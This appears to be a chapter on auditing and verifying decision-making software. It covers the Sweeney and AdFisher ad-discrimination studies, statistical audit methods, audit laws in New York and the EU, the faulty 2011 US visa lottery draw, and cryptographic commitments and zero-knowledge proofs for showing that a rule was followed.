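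These percentages count only the ads that appeared, so they understate the difference on Google.com. The company had 366 ads there for 835 black-identifying names and 66 for 1,349 white-identifying names. There were about 40 arrest ads per hundred black-identifying names and about four per hundred white-identifying names. However, an ad appeared only if the company had bid on that exact full name, so some of this larger gap may reflect which names it chose to bid on.

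Sweeney could not tell who was responsible. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad for the same search, and Google's software gradually showed the version that drew the most clicks more often. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest wordings for black-identifying names, or it might have supplied the same wordings for everyone and people might have clicked on "arrest" more often when the name sounded black. The company told her that it gave Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Only Google and the company had the records that could establish the cause.

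She published despite legal threats, and thanked two of Harvard's lawyers for making it possible. Before announcing her results, she collected another 50 rounds of searches across 30 websites, because the ads could easily change once people knew about them.

Nicholas Diakopoulos recommended the same approach to reporters in 2014. According to the summary of his report, the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, there are three obstacles to demanding transparency: trade secrets, the risk that people will manipulate a published system, and the effort of understanding complex code. Journalists could instead reverse-engineer an algorithm, working out how it behaves from its inputs and outputs. The full text, which appeared as Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), opens with a business similar to Instant Checkmate's, in which perhaps as many as 80 websites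 collected police mug shots and made them easy to find online. A reporter who finds a pattern like Sweeney's can ask the company a specific question about it, even without knowing its cause.

### Five ways to audit a platform

Social scientists audited people long before they audited software. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In later versions, researchers sent employers job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. These studies break the usual rules of research ethics, because the landlords and employers do not consent and lose time on fake applicants. Scholars have accepted this because the evidence is important and hard to get any other way.

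Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the method to internet platforms. They pointed out that a housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, whereas a platform audit usually accuses one large company, which can fight back. They described five designs:

| Design | What researchers do | Main strength | Main risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
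| Code audit | Read the algorithm | Direct access to the rules | Companies keep code secret, and publishing it can help spammers |
| Noninvasive user audit | Survey users or ask them to share their results | Does not disturb the platform or break its terms | No random assignment, faulty memories, and intrusion into users' privacy |
| Scraping audit | Send repeated automated queries | Collects a lot of public information | May break the platform's terms and computer-crime law; no random assignment |
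| Sock puppet audit | Have programs pose as users | Close control, even over sensitive traits such as HIV status | The same legal risk, plus deception and false data |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pay or recruit people to act as testers | Real users are unlikely to break computer-crime law | Cost, and false data if testers pretend to be someone else |

The code audit had worked once, with airline reservation systems. American Airlines ran an early computerised booking system that put the airline's own flights at the top of travel agents' screens, and in 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for a modern platform, whose behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code. The discussion site Reddit had published much of its ranking algorithm, but expert programmers still disagreed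 in public about what it did.

Scraping and sock puppets risked violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Website operators could decide what access to authorise, and their terms of service often banned automated downloading, even of public pages. A lawyer had told one of the paper's authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sandvig and colleagues therefore thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, though they found it absurd that researchers could hire a person to act like a program but could not use a program to act like a person. They wanted Congress to exempt audits in the public interest.

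Courts have since reduced the criminal risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal court in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. A year later, the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. A platform can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

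### How AdFisher worked

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) is the best-known sock puppet audit of the period. The researchers built a tool called AdFisher to study Google's Ad Settings, a page where users could see and edit some of what Google had inferred about them, such as their gender and interests. They wanted to know whether the page was complete, whether editing it changed the ads, and whether the ads discriminated.

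An AdFisher experiment ran as follows:

1. The tool opened ten fresh copies of the Firefox browser on one machine, with no history or cookies. Each copy was a simulated user.
2. It randomly assigned five users to one treatment and five to another, for example setting their gender to female or male.
3. All ten visited a news site, reloaded it several times and recorded the text ads that Google supplied.
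4. The tool repeated this with new users, usually until it had 100 groups of ten.

The groups of ten are called blocks. The ads on offer change over time, so a user who browses on Monday may see different ads from one who browses on Tuesday, whatever their settings. Blocking keeps this from distorting the result, because the analysis compares users only with others who browsed at the same time.

The researchers then needed a test statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two groups are. Sweeney had noticed the word "arrest" herself and counted it. AdFisher instead trained a classifier on the first 90 blocks to guess a user's group from the ads that user saw. It used logistic regression, like the invented lender's rule in the first section, with a weight for each ad's title and web address. The classifier guessed the groups of the 100 users in the last ten blocks, and its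 accuracy was the test statistic. Random guesses would be right about half the time. Testing on new users mattered because anyone who searches thousands of ads will find some patterns that arose by chance, which rarely hold up in new data.

The last step, a permutation test, determines how easily chance could have produced the result. Suppose that there are only eight users, four set to male and four to female, and that the statistic is simply the number of executive job ads the male group saw. The men see 9, 8, 7 and 6 of these ads, a total of 30, and the women see 5, 3, 2 and 1. If the gender setting has no effect, each user would have seen the same ads under either label, and every way of handing out the labels was equally likely. The number of ways to choose four users out of eight is

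8!/(4! × 4!) = 70

Only one of the 70 ways, the actual one, gives the "male" group a total of 30 or more. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the setting has no effect, is 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the smallest one-sided *p*-value possible with eight users split this way. If the "male" group had seen 9, 8, 7 and 5 ads and the "female" group 6, 3, 2 and 1, two of the 70 ways would give the "male" group a total at least as high, and the *p*-value would be 2/70, or about 0.029. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Six users split three and three could not produce one, because there are only 20 ways to split them and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/20, or exactly 0.05.

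When users are grouped into blocks, the test reshuffles their labels only within each block. Each block has ten users, five in each group, so its labels can be arranged in 252 ways, and the ten test blocks together allow 252¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. AdFisher sampled a million of these at random. As a precaution, the researchers reported the upper end of a confidence interval for the *p*-value, which is 0.0000053 when none of the million matches the real result.

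The permutation test also avoids the assumption, common in statistical tests, that each user is independent of the others. That assumption does not hold for online ads because simulated users compete for ads from the same advertisers' budgets, so an ad shown to one may be unavailable to another.

### What the simulated users saw

In the main gender experiment, run in May 2014, 500 simulated men and 500 simulated women visited 100 popular employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India*. The classifier identified the gender setting of 93 percent of the simulated users. The two ads that most strongly predicted that a user was male came from a career coaching service and promoted jobs paying more than $200,000 a year. Google showed them 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women, out of about 21,700 ads for each group.

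This was one of five gender experiments, and the other four found no significant difference:

| Sites visited before collecting ads | Ads collected from | Accuracy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment sites | *Times of India*, May | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| Employment sites | *The Guardian*, July | 57% | 0.12 |
| Employment sites and the ten most popular US sites | *Times of India*, July | 56% | 0.14 |
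| Employment sites | *Times of India*, July | 55% | 0.20 |
| None | *Times of India*, May | 48% | 0.77 |

Running five tests gives five chances of a false positive, so Datta and colleagues multiplied the smallest *p*-value by five. The corrected value, 0.0000265, was still far below 0.05, so the May result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But that result depended almost entirely on one advertiser. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared 48 times instead of 2,170. All 48 went to men, but only 15 of the 1,000 users saw them. On average, one or two of those users would be among the 100 in the test, which is too few for a significant result.

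The substance-abuse experiments were more consistent. Half of the simulated users visited 100 popular websites about substance abuse, while the other half did nothing. None of the 500 users who visited the sites had any interests listed on their Ad Settings page afterwards, but the ads they saw had changed. About a sixth were for a drug and alcohol treatment centre called the Watershed, whose ads the control group never saw. The researchers reported 3,309 Watershed ads, although their breakdown by ad adds up to 3,409. The classifier was right for 81 percent of the test users, and three variations of the experiment in July also found significant differences.

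The likely explanation is remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website. The Watershed's site was among the 100 the users visited, so Google may never have inferred that anyone had a drug problem. But someone looking over the user's shoulder could infer it, and the settings page gave the user no warning. Google's policy prohibited remarketing based on health information. The researchers thought the ads broke this policy, but they could not say whether Google or the treatment centre was at fault.

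Simulated users who visited disability websites saw 1,076 ads for mobility equipment, although the interests Google listed on the settings page had no direct connection with disability. Experiments on mental disorders, infertility and adult websites were inconclusive. The settings page gave users some control. When simulated users removed online dating from their interests, they saw 34 ads containing dating-related words, compared with 109 for users who kept it.

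### What outsiders could not find out

Because AdFisher assigned the gender setting at random, its experiments are strong evidence that changing the setting changed the ads. They are much weaker evidence about who caused the change, and so who was to blame. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, or targeted interests that were more common among men. Google's software might also have learned that men clicked more often. The researchers noted that Google and the advertiser could use the tool to audit each other because they had information that outsiders lacked.

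The experiments also could not measure how many real women missed the ads. Every simulated user was a new browser with no history, running in one location and reading one of two news sites. Real users have years of browsing history, which may affect the ads they see more than a gender setting does. To estimate how common the effect was, the researchers would have needed a random sample of real users and their behaviour, which they considered far too expensive.

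Audits of this kind can detect discrimination by a platform but cannot rule it out, so failing to find a difference is not evidence that Google treated men and women alike. The July experiment did not detect a pattern that was visible in the raw counts. Google could also recognise that all the browsers shared an internet address and treat them differently from ordinary users.

Statistical tests can't settle whether the difference was unjust. Google's policies allowed it to choose ads by gender, and few people object when men and women see ads for different clothes. But Datta and colleagues thought it unjust to steer coaching for well-paid jobs towards men, whatever the cause, because it could widen the pay gap. They estimated that the whole project, which involved 17,370 simulated users and more than 600,000 ads, cost advertisers about $400.

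### Measuring the influence of each input

An auditor who can query a system freely can learn much more. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a way to measure how much each input influences a decision. The auditor needs a set of typical cases and must be able to set every input and see every output, but does not need to read the code.

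Their example is a moving company that uses software to hire staff. The software approves 20 percent of the women who apply. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are closely related, so either could explain the low figure. When the analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the approval rate stays the same. When the analyst does this with lifting ability instead, the approval rate rises by 20 percent. The software is therefore using lifting ability, not gender. This matters legally because the company may be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

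In general, if *Q* is the quantity of interest, such as the share of women approved, the influence of input *i* is

influence of *i* = *Q*(real data) − *Q*(data with input *i* replaced at random)

The auditor draws the replacement values from the data, but independently of everything else about the person. This breaks the link between gender and strength.

The method can also explain a single decision. The influence of an input is then the probability that replacing it changes the outcome. The invented lender's refused applicant had two missed payments and three years in her job. She would have got the loan with one missed payment or none. If 80 percent of applicants have one or none, missed payments have an influence of 0.8 on her refusal. With two missed payments, she would have needed at least seven years in the job. If a quarter of applicants have that, time in the job has an influence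 of 0.25.

Testing inputs one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a system approves only people who are both old and rich. A young, poor applicant would still be refused if only her age or only her wealth changed, so neither input seems to have any influence. Datta, Sen and Zick tested a classifier trained on US census data and found that for more than half of about 19,500 people, no single input influenced the result.

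Their solution was the Shapley value, which economists use to divide money among people who earned it together. The auditor replaces the inputs one after another, measures how much each replacement adds to the chance of a different outcome, and averages the results over every possible order. If half of all applicants are old, half are rich and the two are unrelated, replacing both inputs gives the young, poor applicant a one in four chance of approval. The input replaced second is credited with that entire chance. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each has an influence of one eighth.

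Another experiment compared the measure with ordinary correlation. The researchers trained two income classifiers, one with gender as an input and one without. Removing gender barely changed its correlation with the predictions, which went from 0.218 to 0.215, because other inputs carried much of the same information. The measured influence of gender fell from 0.036 to zero. Men and women can still fare differently when that influence is zero. In one of the researchers' income classifiers, marital status contributed more than sex did to the gap between men and women.

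One weakness of the method is that it can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, because the auditor draws each replacement value randomly and independently. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be poor evidence of how it treats real applicants.

The main obstacle in practice is access, which outsiders can get only if the owner cooperates or a law compels it to. The AdFisher researchers could not set the advertisers' bids or see everything Google knew about a user, so they could not have calculated these measures for its ads. Northpointe, as the owner of COMPAS, could have used the method to tell the Wisconsin court how much Eric Loomis's sex affected his scores without revealing the formula.

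### Audits required by law

By the end of the decade, audits from outside had become an established research method. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 of them. Twenty-one looked for discrimination and 29 for distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets. Researchers had rarely audited code. Lawmakers then began to require companies to arrange their own audits.

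New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Each year an independent auditor must check the tool for race and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70, below the 80 percent guideline that Sweeney used. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish that figure and keep using the tool. The ratio also does not show which input caused the gap, though an experiment or an influence measure might.

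Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covers, but applicants cannot tell those employers from ones that are ignoring the rules. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, analysed the published audits, but it could cover only the employers that chose to post one.

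The city has done little to find the others. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's agency had found one. DLA Piper expected the criticism to bring stricter enforcement.

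The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires more of companies but covers fewer of them. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to internal data. They must also keep a public archive of their ads that records who paid for each one and whether the advertiser targeted or excluded particular groups. Such an archive could have shown whether the coaching service had asked Google to favour men, but not whether Google's software had learned to do so by itself. The Act also bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people based on their health or other sensitive data, which is directly relevant to cases like the rehab ads.

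Compliance has been uneven here too. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X had misled users about verified accounts, left important information out of its ad archive, and obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly by banning scraping in its terms of service.

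## The US visa lottery and proofs that a rule was followed

An outside auditor has to infer what a company's software does from its results, and the company can make this difficult. Kroll and colleagues wanted the system's owner to do this work instead. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article published in its final form in February 2017, they argued that agencies and companies could build software that proves it applied one rule to everyone, even when the rule or the data must stay secret. Their main example was a lottery for American visas. Its rule was simple and public, but nobody outside the government could check that officials had followed it.

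### The lottery and the faulty draw of 2011

When the article appeared, the State Department ran the Diversity Visa Lottery every year to give permanent residence to 50,000 people from countries that sent few immigrants to the United States. Officials sorted the applicants into six regions by country of birth and put each region's applicants in random order. A formula based on recent immigration determined how many people to take from the top of each list. Those people still had to pass an eligibility check.

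Some applicants suspected that the government fixed the draw in favour of people it liked. This suspicion could endanger winners, because others might treat a visa as evidence that its holder had secretly worked with the Americans. Winners therefore needed a way to convince even people who had not entered the lottery that the choice had been random.

In May 2011 the State Department cancelled the results of its draw for 2012 visas. Its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) blamed a computer error and said the results were not the "fair, random selection" that the law required. About 22,000 people had already learned they had been selected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained*. Some of them sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in July, and the department held a new draw from the original entries.

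The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traced the problem to a coding error in a new computer program. For years the department had used a commercial statistics package to put applicants in random order, but in November 2010 managers decided to replace it with the new program, which a contractor wrote. Because of the error, 98 percent of the people the program selected had applied on the first two days. It also chose several members of the same families.

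The contractor had tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct, and the faulty program passed both tests. If the testers had run it on invented entries and counted how many late applicants won, they would have seen the problem at once. But the same company wrote, tested and launched the program, and the department's own verification team was not involved. The firm that ran the old program did not know about the new one and was preparing for the draw as usual.

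### Why publishing the code is neither sufficient nor necessary

Legal scholars had mostly responded to secrecy by demanding openness. Kroll and colleagues thought disclosing a program's source code often would not show that its decisions were fair. Even experts miss errors when they read code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that affected most internet users, came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could inspect, and it went unnoticed for two years. With machine learning, the code may contain only the method of learning, while the rule used to decide people's cases comes from the data.

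Published code may also differ from the code that ran. Many American jurisdictions must certify the software in voting machines, but officials have often installed updated versions that nobody had certified. A reader of the certified code would have learned little about how those machines counted votes.

The visa lottery program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so each run would pick different winners. An official with the genuine program and the genuine list of applicants could run the draw repeatedly until a friend won, and announce that result. If the friend has a one in a hundred chance, this takes a hundred runs on average, which a computer can do quickly. No one could detect the cheating by studying the code, the data or the result, because the program could have produced that result on its first run.

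Full openness would also harm the applicants, who do not want others to know they have applied. If the department instead published a numbered list without names, an official could decide after the draw which person had held the winning number.

The article argued that disclosure is often unnecessary because the cryptographic tools described below can prove facts about a program while keeping it secret. It also gave familiar reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing tax cheats from gaming a published rule.

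These arguments are strongest against publishing only the code. They apply less to software like Colorado's benefits system, because a lawyer who read its rules in plain language could have found the ones that contradicted the law.

### Why black-box testing came last

Kroll and colleagues ranked black-box testing as the least powerful method of evaluating software. A tester who can read the code can run every test that an outsider can, and can also choose better ones. For example, a program that takes the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sets of answers, and an outsider who tries a million of them has covered less than one in a million. A tester who reads the code may find that the program uses only three of the answers, in which case eight tests cover everything it can do.

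An outsider is especially likely to miss a special case that someone has hidden on purpose. Programmers hold a contest to write malicious code that other programmers will overlook. Black-box tests also reveal little about causes. The AdFisher researchers, for example, could not say why men saw more ads for well-paid jobs.

The ranking concerns what testers can learn when they are free to choose a method, but most outsiders in the cases this scholarship studied were not. Reading code is also a poor way to learn how a rule affects a population. For example, nobody could have calculated ProPublica's error rates for Broward County from the COMPAS formula alone.

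Even a tester with full access faces a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for all programs, whether a given program will ever finish running, a question known as the halting problem. Henry Rice later extended the result to any non-trivial property of what a program does. In *Trust But Verify* (2017), Deven Desai, who taught law at Georgia Tech, and Kroll explained this limit to lawyers and argued that demands for transparency could create an illusion of clarity.

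No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it discriminates against women. If one existed, a programmer could write a lending program that first runs the checker on its own code. The program would treat everyone alike if the checker reported discrimination and refuse all women if it reported none, so either report would be wrong.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because a checker can still be right about many particular programs. The invented lender's rule, for example, has three numbers in it, and anyone can analyse it. Large programs are hard to check mainly because they are large and their designers did not plan for checking. The theorem does support the advice in both papers to design software from the start so that others can check the properties that matter.

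Desai and Kroll also argued that government agencies that owe people an explanation should use software that lets them give one. For companies, which usually owe less, they recommended legal protection for employees who report unlawful software. This would help in cases like the emissions-cheating software in cars, which one of its engineers could have reported.

### Procedural regularity and the four tools

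The goal of *Accountable Algorithms* was procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applies one rule, fixed in advance, to every case. The rule must be on record before anyone knows whom it will affect, and others must be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. If the rule uses random numbers, no interested party may control them. The idea comes from due process, which forbids a government from inventing a special procedure for one person. The paper proposed four tools for proving procedural regularity.

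#### Software verification

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. A test shows only that the program worked on the cases someone tried. For the lottery, a programmer might prove that the shuffled list always contains every applicant exactly once. Airbus has used verification for aircraft software, researchers have verified a whole operating system, and some alignment researchers hoped to use it on AI.

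Somebody has to state a property before it can be proved, and proving it takes a lot of work. A correct proof that the 2011 program always selected the right number of people from each region would not have revealed the error.

#### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that anyone may copy. Suppose a department wants to fix a file *x* today without revealing it. It picks a long random key *k* and publishes

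*c* = *H*(*k*, *x*)

where *H* is a hash function, a public formula that turns data of any length into a short string. Later it reveals *x* and *k*, and anyone can apply *H* and compare the result with *c*.

The commitment has to be hiding, which means that nobody can work out *x* from *c*. If the department committed to a number from 0 to 4 without a key, anybody could apply *H* to the five possible numbers and see which gave *c*. A long random key prevents this because there are far too many combinations to try. The commitment also has to be binding, which means that the department cannot find a different file and key that give the same *c*. Such pairs exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a good hash function.

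Making a commitment does not force the department to open it later. Officials could commit to nonsense, lose the key or refuse to reveal it. Everyone would see that something was wrong, and a court could assume the worst about the missing file, but the court still would not know what the file contained.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs address that weakness, because they let the department prove facts about the file while it is still sealed. A well-known example uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Your friend is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, secretly swaps them or leaves them, and shows them to you. Because the colours differ, you can always tell her whether she swapped them, whereas you could only guess if the balls were identical. The chance of guessing right 20 times in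 a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 rounds she should be convinced that the balls differ, even though she still doesn't know which one is red.

Computers can do the same for the result of a calculation. The decision-maker publishes three commitments: *A* to the rule, *B* to one person's data and *C* to the decision. It then proves that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the decision in *C*.

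If *m* and *y* are whole numbers, multiplying the invented lender's formula by ten and rearranging it gives an equivalent rule, which is to refuse anyone for whom 9*m* − *y* is 12 or more. The applicant with two missed payments and three years in her job has 9 × 2 − 3 = 15, so the lender refuses her. The lender commits to the numbers in the rule (*A*), to her 2 and 3 (*B*), and to the refusal (*C*). Then it proves that the hidden numbers in *A* and *B* lead to the result in *C*. It can give her the key to *B* so that she can confirm her own data. If every applicant's proof uses the same *A*, they all know that the lender used the same rule, although none of them has seen it.

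In verifiable computation, a computer proves that it ran a stated program correctly, so others need not run it again. The program is expressed as a list of arithmetic steps, and a longer program produces a longer list. Checking every step would take as much work as running the program, so many modern systems encode the calculation so that any false step causes errors across most of the record. A checker who looks at a few random places will then almost certainly find an error.

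The same method can prove some facts about the rule itself. A lender could run its program twice, once with the applicant's gender reversed, and prove that both runs gave the same result.

#### A random seed nobody controls

The last tool makes a random draw repeatable. The program calculates all its random numbers from one recorded number, called a seed, instead of taking new ones from the operating system. Anyone who has the seed, the program and the data can repeat the draw exactly, but whoever chooses the seed also determines who wins.

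Any single source of seeds has weaknesses. An employee of an American lottery association was convicted of rigging the computer that drew its numbers. A US government agency publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the agency once approved a random number standard that probably contained a backdoor for the National Security Agency. Dice can be weighted. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommended combining numbers from several sources, including the applicants, who could supply a short number on the form.

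### A lottery with five applicants

Suppose five people apply for one visa. The program numbers them in the order they applied: Amal is 0, Bruno 1, Chidi 2, Dana 3 and Elif 4. It adds a number from the department to a number from a public draw and divides the total by five. The remainder is the winner's number.

1. Before applications open, the department publishes a commitment to the program. It also chooses the number 3 and publishes a commitment to that.
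2. When applications close, it publishes commitments to the five entries in order, and gives each applicant the key to her or his own.
3. An outside organisation publicly draws one of five balls, numbered 0 to 4. It draws 4.
4. The department opens its commitment to the number 3. The total is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by five, so Chidi wins.
5. The department publishes a commitment to the result, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program gives that result for the committed entries and these two numbers. It then tells each applicant privately how the draw turned out.

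Neither the department nor the organisation can steer the result alone. If the department's number is 3, drawing ball 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 makes the winner applicant 3, 4, 0, 1 or 2, respectively. Each applicant wins with exactly one ball, so a fair draw gives everyone a one in five chance even if the department chose its number deliberately. The chances are also equal if the ball is rigged but the department's number is random and hidden.

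Now suppose an official wants Dana to win.

| What the official tries | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Replacing the program after the draw with one that picks the next person on the list | The new program does not match the commitment from step 1 |
| Changing the department's number from 3 to 4 after seeing the ball | The new number does not match its commitment |
| Swapping Chidi and Dana on the list after the draw | The entries do not match the commitments from step 2 |
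| Running the draw again until Dana wins | The same two numbers always give Chidi |
| Announcing that Dana won anyway | The department cannot produce a valid proof |
| Leaving out Elif's application | Elif's key is missing or does not open an entry, but she has to check |
| Adding invented applicants, and giving Dana the visa if one of them wins | Nothing in these five steps |

The last cheat is serious because, if the official adds five invented people and the draw uses ten balls, Dana's chance rises from one in five to six in ten. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a footnote and pointed to research on secure electronic voting, which offers ways to show that nobody has added fake ballots.

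The 2011 error would also have passed every check in the table. If the programmer writes "divide by two" instead of "divide by five", the total of 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so Bruno wins, and only the first two applicants can ever win. The department's proof is still valid, because it committed to this program and ran it faithfully. Software verification could have caught the mistake, but only if someone had written down that every applicant must have the same chance. An inspector who compared the code with the law could also have caught it, and the authors wanted an oversight body to do that.

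The design therefore addresses suspicions of favouritism much better than it prevents honest mistakes. For the lottery, the State Department could also have published the code, since the rule was already public and only the applicants' details needed protection.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A rule can be unjust and still apply to everyone in the same way. "Accountable Algorithms" says that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. The gender-reversal proof shows that a lender did not use gender directly, but the lender may still have used features that stand in for it. Proving anything stronger requires an exact definition of fairness, and the dispute over COMPAS showed that reasonable definitions can conflict.

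"Accountable Algorithms" also gives a legal reason for dealing with fairness before a system is put into use. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But employers may consider race when they design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity. An employer that waits for an audit to find bias in its software may therefore have fewer lawful ways to correct it.

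A proof also does not show that the inputs are true. If a clerk records two missed payments for an applicant who missed one, the lender can still prove that it followed its rule in refusing her. The applicant can catch the error because she knows her own history. Sarah Wysocki, the Washington teacher, could not have checked her students' earlier test results in the same way. Visa applicants can also lie, and GAO had reviewed which parts of the lottery programme were vulnerable to fraud.

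In the Houston teachers' case, SAS could have committed to its program and proved that every teacher's score came from it, without revealing the trade secret. Each teacher could have opened the commitment to her own students' data. But her score also depended on the data of thousands of other teachers, and she could not have seen an error in that data.

Someone also has to turn the law into an exact specification. Kroll and colleagues pointed out that legislators often leave laws vague because they cannot agree on the details or foresee every case, and courts settle the meaning later. A programmer cannot leave a gap in the code, so the programmer's reading becomes the rule, as Citron had found in Colorado. *Accountable Algorithms* suggested that agencies publish guidance for developers and review their software periodically. It also told computer scientists that they should never expect a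 complete specification and should keep evidence that would let a court examine a decision afterwards. The sealed record helps with this even if the specification turns out to be wrong, because officials cannot change the record unnoticed.

Finally, proofs cost money. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *On deploying succinct zero-knowledge proofs*, Virza (2017) described their practical impact so far as "modest at best". One reason was that a trusted third party often seemed a cheaper way to get the security people wanted. The State Department could, for instance, pay an accounting firm to watch the draw. A proof has the advantage with applicants who distrust the American government, because they may not trust a firm that it pays.

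### Does a proof make secrecy respectable?

If an agency can prove that it follows a secret rule, it has a new argument for keeping the rule secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) designed a system of records in which an agency could prove to the public that it had obeyed classified laws. The paper opens with a passage from Kafka in which the people are convinced that the nobles apply the secret laws scrupulously, but still find it painful to be ruled by laws they do not know.

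A proof that an agency followed a hidden rule can show a person that she was not singled out. But it does not let her argue that the rule is unlawful or gets her situation wrong, or find out what she should do differently. In *Chianne D. v. Harris*, the judge ordered Florida to state the income limit in its notices ending Medicaid coverage, and a proof that kept the rule secret would not disclose that limit. *Odd Numbers*, an essay on the field in the magazine *Real Life*, argued more generally that algorithms alone cannot meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable.

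Kroll and colleagues replied that total openness was often impossible and disclosing nothing was unacceptable, so the practical question was how to oversee a system with partial information. Courts already work with partial information when they seal juvenile records, protect classified documents and exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. Under the proposal, a court could also order the agency to open its commitments, and would then know that this was the rule the agency had used. Kroll and colleagues suggested that lawmakers could require companies either to adopt these tools or to show their code and data at least to courts.

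The comparison with courts is only partly convincing. Rules of evidence keep some facts from a jury, but the parties know the law under which the court will decide, unlike people subject to an agency's secret rule. The reply is much stronger where a system hides personal data and publishes the rule, as in the visa lottery. It is also strong where the alternative is a secret rule with no proof, as it was for people with credit scores. A proof would have been an improvement for them, though it might also have helped credit bureaus resist demands for the formula.

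### Proofs for machine-learning models

In 2017 the main technical doubt was whether it was practical to prove the output of a learned model. A large model performs billions of arithmetic steps for a single answer, and proving a step takes far more work than carrying it out. Proof methods have since become much more efficient. In 2021 Liu, Xie and Zhang's system zkCNN proved one prediction by an image-recognition network with 15 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in about 88 seconds. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, almost 900 times as many, in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

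The leading language models of 2026 are much larger than that, and they run many times to produce a long answer. But scoring systems are usually much smaller. COMPAS, for instance, used at most 137 questions. Even at 15 minutes per decision, an agency with a million cases a year would need only about 29 machines running constantly. For most of the systems that worried scholars from 2014 to 2017, computing power is no longer a good reason to refuse a proof.

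It is harder to prove how a model was trained than to prove what it did. A company might commit to a model and apply it consistently, but have trained it on data the company had no right to use. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* showed that a model's owner can prove facts about its training without revealing the model or the data. The paper used logistic regression, the same method as the invented lender. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers argued that companies will not give auditors unrestricted access, and that most auditors are businesses paid by the companies they audit. A proof that anyone can check would avoid both problems.

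Proofs for neural networks are still slow to produce. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Training can take many thousands of steps, and proving 10,000 of them at that speed would take about 104 days.

Zero-knowledge proofs have spread mainly through private business. According to *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022), their use in cryptocurrencies to hide transaction details on a public record showed that they were practical. The bank ING developed a way for customers to show that a figure such as their income falls within a required range without revealing the figure. Researchers have also proposed using them to check votes and verify nuclear warheads.

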